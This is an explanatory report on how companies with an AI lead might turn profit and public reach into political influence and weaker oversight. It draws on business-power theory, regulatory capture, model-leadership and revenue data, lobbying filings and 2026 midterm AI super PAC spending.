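# How Private Groups Could Turn an AI Advantage into Political Power and Weaker Government Oversight

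## What it means to turn an AI advantage into political power

Business power is the ability of companies to affect what governments do. Economists and political scientists have studied it for more than half a century, mostly in older industries such as oil, railroads and banking. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a new case. A small number of companies build the most capable systems, many others buy access to them, and governments both regulate these companies and use their products. The worry is that companies with a technological lead could use it to gain political power, and then use that power to weaken the public bodies that oversee them.

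The concern applies to any AI-integrated private group, meaning a company or other non-state organisation whose work depends heavily on capable AI, whether it builds the AI or buys it. This includes AI developers, which are companies that train their own leading models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. It would also include an insurer that settles claims with a rented model, or a lobbying firm that drafts its submissions with one.

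### The chain of conversions

For an AI advantage to end in weaker government oversight, several things have to happen, and each of them can fail to happen.

1. Capable AI brings the group profit and public reach. It does work that rivals cannot do, or does it more cheaply, and so earns rent, which is profit above what a competitive market would leave it. A popular product also gives it a channel to millions of people. The link fails if rivals catch up quickly or if competition passes the gain on to customers.
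2. Profit and reach buy or attract influence over policy. The group can pay for influence, or officials may come to it because it knows the technology. The link fails if the group spends nothing on politics, or if opponents match it.
3. Government comes to depend on the group for systems, advice or even help with oversight. The link fails if the government has its own experts or can switch supplier.
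4. Oversight weakens. Lawmakers drop a rule or fill it with exemptions, or an agency stops enforcing it. The link fails if a dependent government enforces its rules anyway.
5. Weaker oversight protects the advantage that the group began with. The link fails if the missing rule would have cost the group little, or if its absence helps rivals just as much.

Adopters can turn an AI advantage into political power the same way developers can, though their advantage will probably be shorter-lived, since a rival can often rent the same model. A contractor that runs a benefits office on somebody else's AI could still become very hard to replace.

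The order can also vary. oiip's *Infrastructural Capture* describes a loop in which large technology firms supply the US government's digital infrastructure, gain political leverage from its reliance on them, and use that leverage to shape the next round of policy and purchasing. A firm could enter this loop through a sale, without lobbying. A sale alone, however, is weak evidence of such reliance. OpenAI signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, according to The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too* (2026), but the size of the contract does not show whether the Pentagon could manage without it.

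Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, starts from a minimal definition of power, in which Alice has power over Bob if she can get him to do things he would not otherwise do. This is a demanding standard to apply to government, because a law that pleases a company does not show that the company has power if the legislature would have passed it anyway. Lazar measures power by its degree (how much Alice can do to Bob), its scope (how much of Bob's life it touches) and its concentration (how many people Alice has power over). One of his examples applies directly to public reach. Someone who can shift each voter in an evenly divided country by a fraction of a per cent has very little power over any single voter but a great deal over the result.

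### Instrumental power: acting on politics directly

*The Power of Business* (Fuchs and Lederer, 2007) divides business power into instrumental, structural and discursive facets to evaluate the claim that power had moved from states to business. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) applies the same division to AI and counts the benefits to governments as well as to corporations. AI that strengthens a company may also strengthen the state.

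Instrumental power is influence that a company gains by acting on politics directly, through lobbying, donations or hiring officials. The classic account is the Chicago economist George Stigler's 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation*, which argues that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. An industry can use the state's power to coerce, which no company has, to get subsidies, keep out new firms, hold back substitute products or fix prices. In return, it offers political parties the votes and resources they need. A small industry can beat a large public because each voter loses only a little from a favour to the industry, often too little to justify the effort of finding out about it.

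Stigler's plainest example is the weight limits that every American state had placed on trucks by the early 1930s. Railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks and wanted the limits low. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds on a truck that served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Comparing states, Stigler found that limits were higher where farms had more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (trucks threatened long hauls less) and where more of the roads had a good surface. Together these factors explain about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

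Two points matter here for judging AI companies. First, the railroads had organised opponents, and truck weight limits tended to be looser where farmers had many trucks. Second, the comparison across states shows only that the rules matched the parties' interests, not what anyone did to get them. Stigler calls the railroads' participation "incontrovertible" in Texas and Louisiana, but he infers it elsewhere.

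Stigler argued that established industries seldom ask for cash subsidies because new entrants would share them, so they prefer barriers that keep entrants out. Lax AI rules would also benefit new entrants, so a leading developer might gain more from a strict rule that only large firms can afford to follow. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a related point by the economist Sam Peltzman, that requiring US drug makers to prove new drugs safe and effective may benefit health overall but burden small innovators far more than established firms. An assessor therefore has to check whether strict rules, as well as weak ones, protect established firms.

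Even so, many later readers think Stigler's famous sentence goes too far. A fifty-year retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the core weaknesses of Stigler's article. Stigler himself described limits on what an industry gets. When the US government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 per cent, because small firms have more weight in politics than in the market.

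### Structural power: being needed

Structural power is influence that a firm has because officials need its investment, jobs or services, even if it does not lobby. The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the best-known account in *Politics and Markets* (1977), calling it "the privileged position of business". Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* explains the reasoning. Businesspeople largely control jobs, prices and growth. Governments fall when the economy goes badly, but in a market economy they can only offer companies inducements to invest, not order them to. An official who understands this will favour business and, in Lindblom's words, "does not have to be bribed, duped, or pressured to do so."

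Blokland's example is the car factory that Tesla opened in 2022 in Brandenburg, a German state of about 2.5 million people. The factory was expected to bring 12,000 jobs at the start and an estimated five billion euros of investment. That gave the state's leaders an obvious reason to support it whether or not Tesla pressed them, and they enthusiastically took up the planned work, which included clearing 300 hectares of forest and moving a railway station two kilometres. Tesla also complained publicly about German permit procedures, so the case mixes structural with instrumental power. The procedures still constrained Tesla, at least in part. It had planned to start production in July 2021 but was still waiting for its final building permit at the beginning of 2022.

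With AI, officials may need a company for a service. An agency that pays pensions through one company's system has a reason to hesitate before fining that company, much as Brandenburg had a reason to be helpful. This extends Lindblom's argument beyond investment and jobs, and it requires separate evidence.

*Political Science and the Study of Corporate Power* (1987) objects that Lindblom's original argument exaggerates how much investment decisions matter to the economy and underestimates what politicians can do to steer them. It adds that businesspeople are not the only ones who need inducements to do their jobs. Paster, in *Theory*, asks how capitalist countries came to adopt social benefits and workers' rights that raise labour costs if employers are so privileged. Business power also sometimes fails. In 2018 a Dutch government plan to abolish a dividend tax, which would have benefited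 several large multinationals, collapsed before it took effect. *How does business power operate?* uses the episode to argue that perceptions are the key to how business power changes over time.

Duck of Minerva's *Structural Power in Latin America* (2016) makes the same condition explicit: policymakers may rule out a reform if they *think* it will hurt investment. So if structural power blocked a rule on AI, memos, testimony or interviews should show officials worrying about what the company might withdraw. An assessor can look for that evidence, which the company's size does not provide.

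### Discursive power: describing the problem

Discursive power is influence over how people describe a problem and which answers seem reasonable. Suppose a developer persuades lawmakers that careless customers cause AI harm, and the legislature spends its year debating duties for customers. The developer has then escaped regulation without having to defeat a bill. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) gives this kind of framing as an example of agenda-setting.

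Lindblom also argued that business can keep unwelcome issues off the public agenda. He suspected that companies answer to public preferences they have themselves shaped, though he thought this needed much more investigation. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* (2025) argues that large firms can shape academic priorities in AI because they control the resources that frontier research requires and decide which universities get access.

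This is the hardest form to prove. A company's description of a problem may spread because the company has money or because the description is correct, and independent experts may have described the problem the same way first.

### Four terms from American politics

Much of the evidence about AI companies and politics comes from the United States. Lobbying there means contacting lawmakers, regulators or their staff to inform or persuade them about a policy. Charities and unions do it too. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. The revolving door is the movement of staff back and forth between government and the companies it oversees.

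Preemption means that a federal law overrides or bars state laws on the same matter. A company may want it simply to avoid fifty different sets of rules, and the effect on the public depends on what the federal law contains. Wei and colleagues count preemption as a possible result of regulatory capture only when the federal policy is worse than it should be.

Groups on either side of the argument about AI rules can engage in any of these activities. The Star reports that OpenAI, Palantir and Anthropic, or their executives, supported different candidates in the 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. A group that pays for a campaign exercises instrumental power whether it wants stricter or looser rules, and the same tests apply in both cases.

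### When influence becomes capture

Wei and colleagues count industry influence on policymakers as regulatory capture only if it works through an identifiable mechanism and produces a policy outcome that goes against the public interest. That outcome can be the content of a rule, the way an agency enforces it, or the state of the institutions themselves, such as an agency with too little money to act. The paper lists 15 mechanisms, including lobbying, the revolving door, and funding academics. Its definition of industry includes companies that deploy AI as well as those that develop it.

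A policy counts as capture only if companies influenced it and the public is worse off as a result. If a developer tells a safety agency that its planned test would miss a dangerous behaviour, and the agency adopts a better test, the company has influenced policy and may have profited. But the public is better off, so this is not capture. Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation desirable because companies know things about their systems that regulators do not. If a legislature cuts every agency's budget in a recession and the AI office loses its inspectors, companies benefit and the public loses. This is a policy failure rather than capture if no company sought the cut, and calling it capture would lead reformers to address the wrong cause.

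This definition of regulatory capture is wider than the one in most AI debates. Commentators usually mean that large firms back strict rules to shut out small ones, but Wei and colleagues also include companies lobbying to weaken a rule until it can't protect anyone. Commentators trace the narrower idea to Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that his article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture." R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* applies the narrower idea to AI, arguing that lawmakers without expertise turn to the firms they mean to regulate and end up with "well-meaning guardrails that double as moats." It calls this a textbook case, but to meet the two-part definition, someone would have to show that a particular rule harmed the public on balance and that the firms' advice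 caused it.

The weak point of the definition is "the public interest", because people disagree about what AI rules should achieve. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals. An assessor cannot settle that disagreement but can state, before looking at the outcome, which goal the policy was supposed to serve. Otherwise, the assessor could call any policy they dislike "capture". Companies also have reasons to accuse each other of capture, and Wei and colleagues doubt that some of these accusations are sincere.

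### Questions for an assessor, in order

1. How large is the group's technical lead, meaning the gap in time or performance between the AI it can use and what its rivals or the government can use? Does the lead bring rent, or only sales?
2. How much of the money has gone into lobbying and elections, and for which policies?
3. Does AI make the group's persuasion or lobbying work better than the same money would have done without it?
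4. Can officials judge the group's AI without relying on what the group tells them?
5. Could the government replace the group's systems, and at what cost and delay?
6. Has oversight weakened, measured against a goal stated in advance? If so, which mechanism produced the change, and would it have happened anyway?
7. Does the change protect the group's lead, and would more capable AI make that protection stronger?
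8. Which safeguard would break the particular link that the evidence supports?

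## Measuring the advantage and the profit it brings

An assessor can measure a technical lead in test scores or in months. Months are more useful because the extra profit from a lead lasts only as long as the lead does. The number of months depends on whom the group is compared with: other leading developers, people using free models, or everyone without access to what the group keeps in-house.

### How long the top model stays first

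The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median leading model held it for about seven weeks.

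The turnover continued in November 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that it set an ECI record of 174. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

A model's lead of seven weeks can be part of a longer lead for its company. OpenAI followed GPT-5.4 Pro with the higher-scoring GPT-5.5 Pro after exactly seven weeks, so the same company stayed in front. Small differences in score mean little. In mid-2026 Epoch gave GPT-5.5 Pro 161.3 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 161.0, with an uncertainty range of more than ten points around each. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer method that lets Epoch compare two models directly, which is the comparison to ask for when a company claims to be ahead.

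### How far open-weight models trail

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it, so these models limit how long a developer can charge for something nobody else offers. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, measures the lag with a simple formula:

gap = D − T

In the formula, D is the date an open model came out and T is the earliest date on which a closed model had reached the same score. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. It scored 51 on the index used, while the best closed model at the time scored 60. The formula therefore measures how long it took to match GPT-5.4 and can't be used to predict how long it will take to match the current leader.

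In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models behind the frontier since January at four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The lag varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about seven months for a test of furniture assembly and, in October 2026, six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The same page gives an average of three months for general capability in October 2025, so the general gap has not obviously narrowed. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the cyber gap had narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. An assessor should use the lag for the type of work the group sells.

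### What developers hold back

Public rankings mostly cover models that the public can use. Epoch's table lists one unreleased Google DeepMind system, AI Co-Mathematician, but gives it no score. A developer's lead in unreleased models may be longer than any ranking shows, and that lead also affects how far the developer can automate its own research.

Developers also release some capabilities only to selected users. When OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the public version refused advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers had the full cyber capabilities. By November, OpenAI was offering a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber, only to approved security customers. That model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

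Anthropic also restricts access to one of its models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer cyber and biology safeguards, and TecAdmin reports that it is open only to organisations that pass a verification programme and to some enterprise customers. Anthropic lists both at the same price per use, so much of the benefit of exclusivity may go to the organisations it admits, though Anthropic decides which ones those are.

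Early access to an AI model can be very valuable. Partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software bugs before the model's public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. The timing is consistent with Mythos contributing to the increase, but it does not show how many of the bugs the model found.

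AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that the gap between closed and open models gives cyber defenders time to prepare, so restricting access to a model is not in itself evidence that the developer is seeking profit. For each model, an assessor should ask the developer for the dates of first internal use, first access for partners (including any government agency), and public release.

### How a lead becomes rent

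If an insurer settles claims with AI while its rivals still use staff, its cost per claim falls. The market price does not, because the rivals' costs still set it, so the insurer keeps the savings. It may also settle in an hour claims that take its rivals a week, which brings in customers without a price cut.

Normally the rivals would soon rent the same model. Exclusive access makes the lead last longer, because the rivals can't rent a model that the developer reserves for chosen partners or that the insurer built and will not sell.

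Scale then lowers costs further. Training a model costs the same however many claims it handles, so the training cost per claim falls as the number of claims grows. Large buyers can also get cheaper computing. Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that computing capacity bought at short notice costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Only a company that can commit money years ahead gets the lower price.

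The rent ends when enough rivals have an equally good system. Insurers then undercut each other until the price is close to the new, lower cost, and the savings go to customers through lower prices.

### A worked example

Suppose a task costs $100 when staff do it and $20 with AI, and a group does it a million times a month. The rent from the lead is

R = n × (p − c) × (L − d) − F

where n is the number of tasks a month, p the price per task, c the cost with AI, L the length of the lead in months, d the months that pass before the system works, and F any one-off cost of setting it up. The basic case assumes that rivals' costs hold the price at $100, that the $20 covers everything including human checking, that volume stays constant, and that the price drops to $20 on the day the lead ends. The group then earns $80 million a month.

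| Assumption | Lead of 4 months | Lead of 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | $320 million | $1,920 million |
| Competition pushes the price down to $60 | $160 million | $960 million |
| The system takes 3 months to set up | $80 million | $1,680 million |
| Set-up costs $100 million | $220 million | $1,820 million |
| Set-up takes 3 months and costs $100 million | loss of $20 million | $1,580 million |

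In the basic case, the 24-month lead is worth six times as much as the four-month lead. The practical difference is larger, because delay and set-up costs can eliminate the profit from a four-month lead but reduce the profit from a 24-month lead only slightly. If open-weight models follow about four months behind, a group whose only advantage is early access to a good model may earn no rent. To earn close to the amounts in the right-hand column, it would need something rivals cannot download, such as an exclusive model, private data or a long contract.

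The exception is that six four-month leads in a row bring in as much as one 24-month lead if the group does not have to pay for set-up each time. Rapid turnover among top models is therefore not enough to judge how much a company can profit. An assessor also needs to check whether the same company keeps returning to the top.

### Who keeps the gain

The group that does the task does not necessarily keep the $80 saving. Suppose that $15 of the $20 is the AI developer's fee and $5 pays staff to check the work. Anthropic spent about $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 and had revenue of about $17 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). At that ratio, about $9 of the $15 fee goes to cloud and chip suppliers, leaving about $6 for the developer's salaries, other costs and profit.

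The split depends on bargaining power. If the insurer has no other model to use, the developer could raise its fee from $15 to $85 a task and leave the insurer only $10. If all insurers rent the same model, competition between them passes the saving on to policyholders. A company that adopts AI keeps the gain only until its rivals adopt it too, and a developer can keep its share only while customers have no good substitute. Suppliers profit most when computing is scarce, regardless of which developer is ahead.

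It is harder to establish how much adopters gain. Anthropic, which both develops Claude and uses it heavily, said Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its codebase in September, and its yearly revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). But customers' demand for Claude could have produced that rise even if staff had written all the code themselves.

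Faster work does not always bring in money. In the worked example, somebody pays for every task that becomes cheaper. In a real company, a programmer may write code much faster but then wait for a colleague to review it, or may finish a product that nobody wants. An assessor who multiplies time saved by wages can therefore overstate the rent.

Developers' sales are growing very fast, but they also do not show whether customers gain more from AI than they spend on it. At the end of September, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950, as Financial Express also reports.

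### Revenue, losses and cash

The latest quarterly figures for the two best-known developers, for July to September 2026, differ a good deal in reliability.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96 billion | about $10 billion |
| Operating loss | $567 million | $10.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Origin of the figures | prospectus filed with the US securities regulator | press reports of a presentation to investors |

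Anthropic's numbers deserve more trust, since a company can be liable for false statements in a prospectus, but they still need careful reading. The adjusted margin leaves out stock-based pay and charitable charges. Anthropic also had a net loss of $23.3 billion in the quarter, but Nolan explains that most of it was an accounting charge on notes that had risen in value. An assessor can learn little about the business from that charge.

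OpenAI's figures come from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which relies on other outlets' reports. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) cites a Financial Times figure of $13.5 billion for the quarterly operating loss. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues also aren't directly comparable. According to the Russian-language article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

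Annualized revenue, which scales a recent period's sales up to a full year, is an even weaker measure. Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave a figure of about $50 billion in October, replacing the roughly $70 billion it had told investors a month before. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November.

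OpenAI also expects to spend far more cash than it takes in. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that the company expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. The same report projects that revenue will triple to $105 billion in 2027, which implies about $35 billion in 2026, less than the cash OpenAI would burn that year.

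On these figures OpenAI earns no rent, and whether Anthropic does depends on which costs one counts. Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO* cites people familiar with the company who put its gross margin at 85 per cent. Gross margin normally deducts only the direct cost of serving customers, so Anthropic probably charges well above that cost. It then spends the money on computing and the next model. A high gross margin suggests pricing power but does not amount to rent, because the company still has to recover its fixed costs.

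An AI company can have the money and reach to seek political power without making a profit. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Investors provide such sums because they expect rent later, but a company can spend them on lawyers or lobbyists now. OpenAI's roughly 100 million paying ChatGPT customers make up 8.5 per cent of its weekly users, which puts the total at nearly 1.2 billion people.

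### Concentrated capital against falling prices

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, argue that this concentration of money is a larger danger than the data centres that many American communities are fighting. They call the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies "the greatest existential risk facing society today." US companies are spending about $750 billion on data centres this year, but the market for enterprise software alone is about twice that size. Schneier and Sanders think AI companies want the value of whole industries, including law, teaching and medicine.

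Their best evidence is a case in Saline township, Michigan, where local officials voted to reject a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued the town of 3,000 people and forced a settlement that let the project go ahead. The case shows that money can override a public decision without better technology. But a well-funded warehouse developer could have sued too, so the case does not show that AI money is more dangerous than other money.

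An economist could reply that competition will pass the gains on to customers before AI companies can capture whole industries. Good evidence supports this. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. Fable 5.2 costs 20 per cent less than its predecessor. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Schneier and Sanders concede that cheaper models running on people's own devices may reduce the demand for data centres.

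The reply answers the prediction about whole industries better than it answers the political worry. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, yet its revenue rose by $5.4 billion. A large company with cash can pay for a lawsuit or a campaign even when its margins are thin.

Current prices may not last, either. OpenAI's investors are covering part of the cost of its customers' usage, and Google planned to double the price of Gemini 4 Carbon on 30 November, when its launch discount was due to end. Staying at the frontier also requires enormous spending. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Access to older levels of performance could therefore be cheap even if only a handful of companies can afford to compete at the frontier.

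Schneier and Sanders are therefore right that falling prices do not remove the political risk, though they assert rather than show that it is the greatest risk. Company accounts offer a partial test of the economic reply. If substitutes are reducing pricing power, margins should fall as open models catch up. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19 to 15 per cent in the third quarter, but largely because of expensive short-term computing rather than competition.

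## Following the money into lobbying and elections

AI companies could afford to spend far more on politics than they do. To find out what they spend, an assessor has to combine several public records, because no single record covers lobbying, federal elections and state campaigns.

### Which records to use

In the United States, companies and lobbying firms file quarterly reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. On the standard form, used in Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026), a company with its own lobbyists gives its total lobbying expenses, and an outside lobbying firm gives its total income from a client. The filer also lists the bills it lobbied on and the offices it contacted but does not divide the total among them, so the reports do not show how much Meta spent on AI rather than on tax or child safety. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos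 EUA* (2026) adds that the filings do not show which side a company took on a listed topic or whether it got anything for the money.

The reports leave out most lobbying of state officials, grants to universities and think tanks, and the work of advisers whose lobbying takes up less than a fifth of the time they spend working for a client.

Lobbying filings are also easy to add up wrongly. LegiList, which republishes them, shows two reports from Anthropic for the second quarter of 2025, an original for $910,000 and an amended one for $920,000. Counting only the amended report gives the correct 2025 total of $3.13 million, while counting both gives $4.04 million. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) correctly reports that Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026, $3.53 million, than in all of 2025, but someone who had counted both reports would conclude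 the opposite.

Election money appears in filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Super political action committees (super PACs) have to name their donors and itemise what they spend for or against each federal candidate. Ordinary PACs can give to candidates directly. Anthropic set one up in April 2026, AnthroPAC, which relies on voluntary employee contributions. Federal law caps these at $5,000 per person per year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

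The FEC filings have two large gaps. Nonprofit advocacy groups can usually keep their donors secret, and they can run issue adverts without reporting them as election spending. Super PACs can also hide who finally receives their money by paying a company that then pays someone else. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, filed a complaint with the FEC alleging that super PACs in the pro-AI network Leading the Future had hidden payments this way.

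The main source for Europe is the EU Transparency Register, where organisations that lobby the EU institutions declare their yearly lobbying costs, usually as a range, along with their staff numbers and the legislation they track. The figures are self-reported, are published with a delay, and exclude lobbying of national governments such as Germany's or France's. They are also hard to compare with quarterly American totals.

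Some money reaches politicians without appearing in lobbying reports. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* lists pledges by Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft towards a White House ballroom that President Trump wanted, and a $25 million gift from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife to Trump's political action committee. A search of FEC records finds the gift but not the pledges.

### What the main companies spend on lobbying

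The figures below come from company filings, as press outlets and the campaign group Issue One have reported them.

| Company | July–September 2025 | More recent quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.8 million | nearly $6 million (April–June 2026) |
| Google/Alphabet | $3.6 million | $5.3 million (April–June 2026) |
| Microsoft | $2 million | about $3 million (April–June 2026) |
| Nvidia | $1.9 million | $2.15 million (July–September 2026) |
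| Anthropic | $1.01 million | $2.11 million (July–September 2026) |
| OpenAI | $0.92 million | $1.53 million (July–September 2026) |

Most of the 2025 column comes from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), and the April–June figures come from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). The two Google figures may cover different filings, so an assessor should check the apparent jump before relying on it.

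Anthropic's and OpenAI's lobbying spending is growing fast from a low base. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reported that Anthropic spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of 2023, the year it first registered. Anthropic still spends much less than Meta. Its spending is also tiny for a company of its size, at about one dollar on federal lobbying for every $8,000 of the third-quarter revenue in its prospectus.

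The July–September figures for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). They total $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, gave a total of $7.5 million for the same quarter. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods, since Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying and the other two use the lobbying law's. That makes the companies harder to compare, but it cannot explain why the watchdog's total is higher than the sum of their filings. The watchdog probably added the income that outside lobbying firms reported, though this is unconfirmed. Doing so would count those fees twice, because a company's own total normally includes them.

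Larger totals for 2025 cover different spending. Bloomberg's *Silicon Valley pours out lobbying, cash & flattery to win over Trump* (2026) reports that the largest technology and AI companies spent $109 million on lobbying across all subjects. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports almost $130 million in AI-related lobbying by organizations of any kind.

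Anthropic's latest lobbying filing lists AI provisions in a child-safety bill, export controls, and a bill on who pays for data centres' electricity. OpenAI lobbied on topics including cybersecurity evaluations of its most advanced models and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. According to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that the companies want government support as much as they want to deter regulation. An assessor who looks only for attempts to block rules will miss the lobbying for government support.

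### The two networks in the 2026 midterms

Much larger sums went into the congressional elections of November 2026, through two networks with opposite aims.

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and wants light federal regulation to replace differing state laws. Its main donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $50 million, and Greg and Anna Brockman, who gave $25 million. It has one super PAC for Republican primaries, another for Democratic ones, and a nonprofit arm, Build American AI.

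Public First, which two former members of Congress founded in response, wants stricter rules and opposes preemption. Anthropic gave Public First's nonprofit arm $20 million in February 2026. The company later said the money could not pay for election adverts, but a gift that covers a group's other costs can free up other donors' money for them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself.

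Brockman's donation was personal and Anthropic's came from the company, so neither network is simply one developer's campaign.

| | Leading the Future | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised or promised | $140 million in commitments | nearly $50 million early in 2026 |
| Itemised election spending, late October | $34.8 million | $24.4 million |
| Spending reported after the election | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
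| Backed congressional candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The bottom two rows come from a syndicated report that NDTV Profit carried a few days after the vote. One of the uncalled races was the Senate contest in Mississippi, where Leading the Future backed the sitting Republican, Cindy Hyde-Smith. Leading the Future's final tally must therefore be 41, 42 or 43 out of 48 (between 85 and 90 per cent). Public First's rate was 59 per cent.

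The totals differ because they measure different things. The $140 million is what donors promised, and headlines that call Leading the Future a "$100 million super PAC" also refer to its funds rather than its spending. The late October row counts only itemised spending on particular races. The post-election figures include spending from the last days of the campaign and possibly spending on other activities, such as issue adverts and state candidates. The $63 million for Public First is the group's own figure.

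Which network spent more depends on the count used. Leading the Future had spent about $10 million more than Public First in the late October count, but about $9 million less in the post-election count. An assessor should compare the two networks' final FEC filings over the same dates, and list nonprofit and state spending separately.

Groups outside these networks also spent money on the elections. Guardrails Alliance, which is critical of AI, spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, whom Leading the Future had endorsed, and more than $1 million against Aaron Flint, a Republican in Montana. Both candidates lost. AI was one of the largest single issues for outside groups in 2026, but it was far from the largest source of money. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent $166 million, and Elon Musk contributed more than $445 million.

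### Why win rates mislead

Suppose a group supports 40 candidates who each have a 97 per cent chance of winning and eight who each have a 50 per cent chance. Even if its adverts change no votes, it should expect 38.8 wins from the first set and four from the second, or about 43 out of 48. Leading the Future's result fits this pattern. NDTV Profit reports that it supported many candidates in safe seats, and Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites WIRED's finding that most of the candidates it backed in competitive races lost.

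Leading the Future and Public First want opposite laws, but both networks can count Kevin Hern's win in Oklahoma's Senate primary as a victory. Hern received about $473,000 in support from Leading the Future and $808,000 from Public First. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* noted at the time that he was already the front-runner.

Other lobbies have similar records. The New Arab's *US midterms 2026* (2026) cites data showing that 169 of 185 candidates backed by pro-Israel groups (91 per cent) won. Yet those groups lost in Michigan's Democratic Senate primary, where they reportedly made their largest single investment, close to $30 million.

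A group may back likely winners because it wants a hearing from people who will be in office, and a donation to someone sure to win may earn more goodwill than one to someone sure to lose. The aim would be to gain access rather than to change election results, and the evidence would be in meetings and votes after January.

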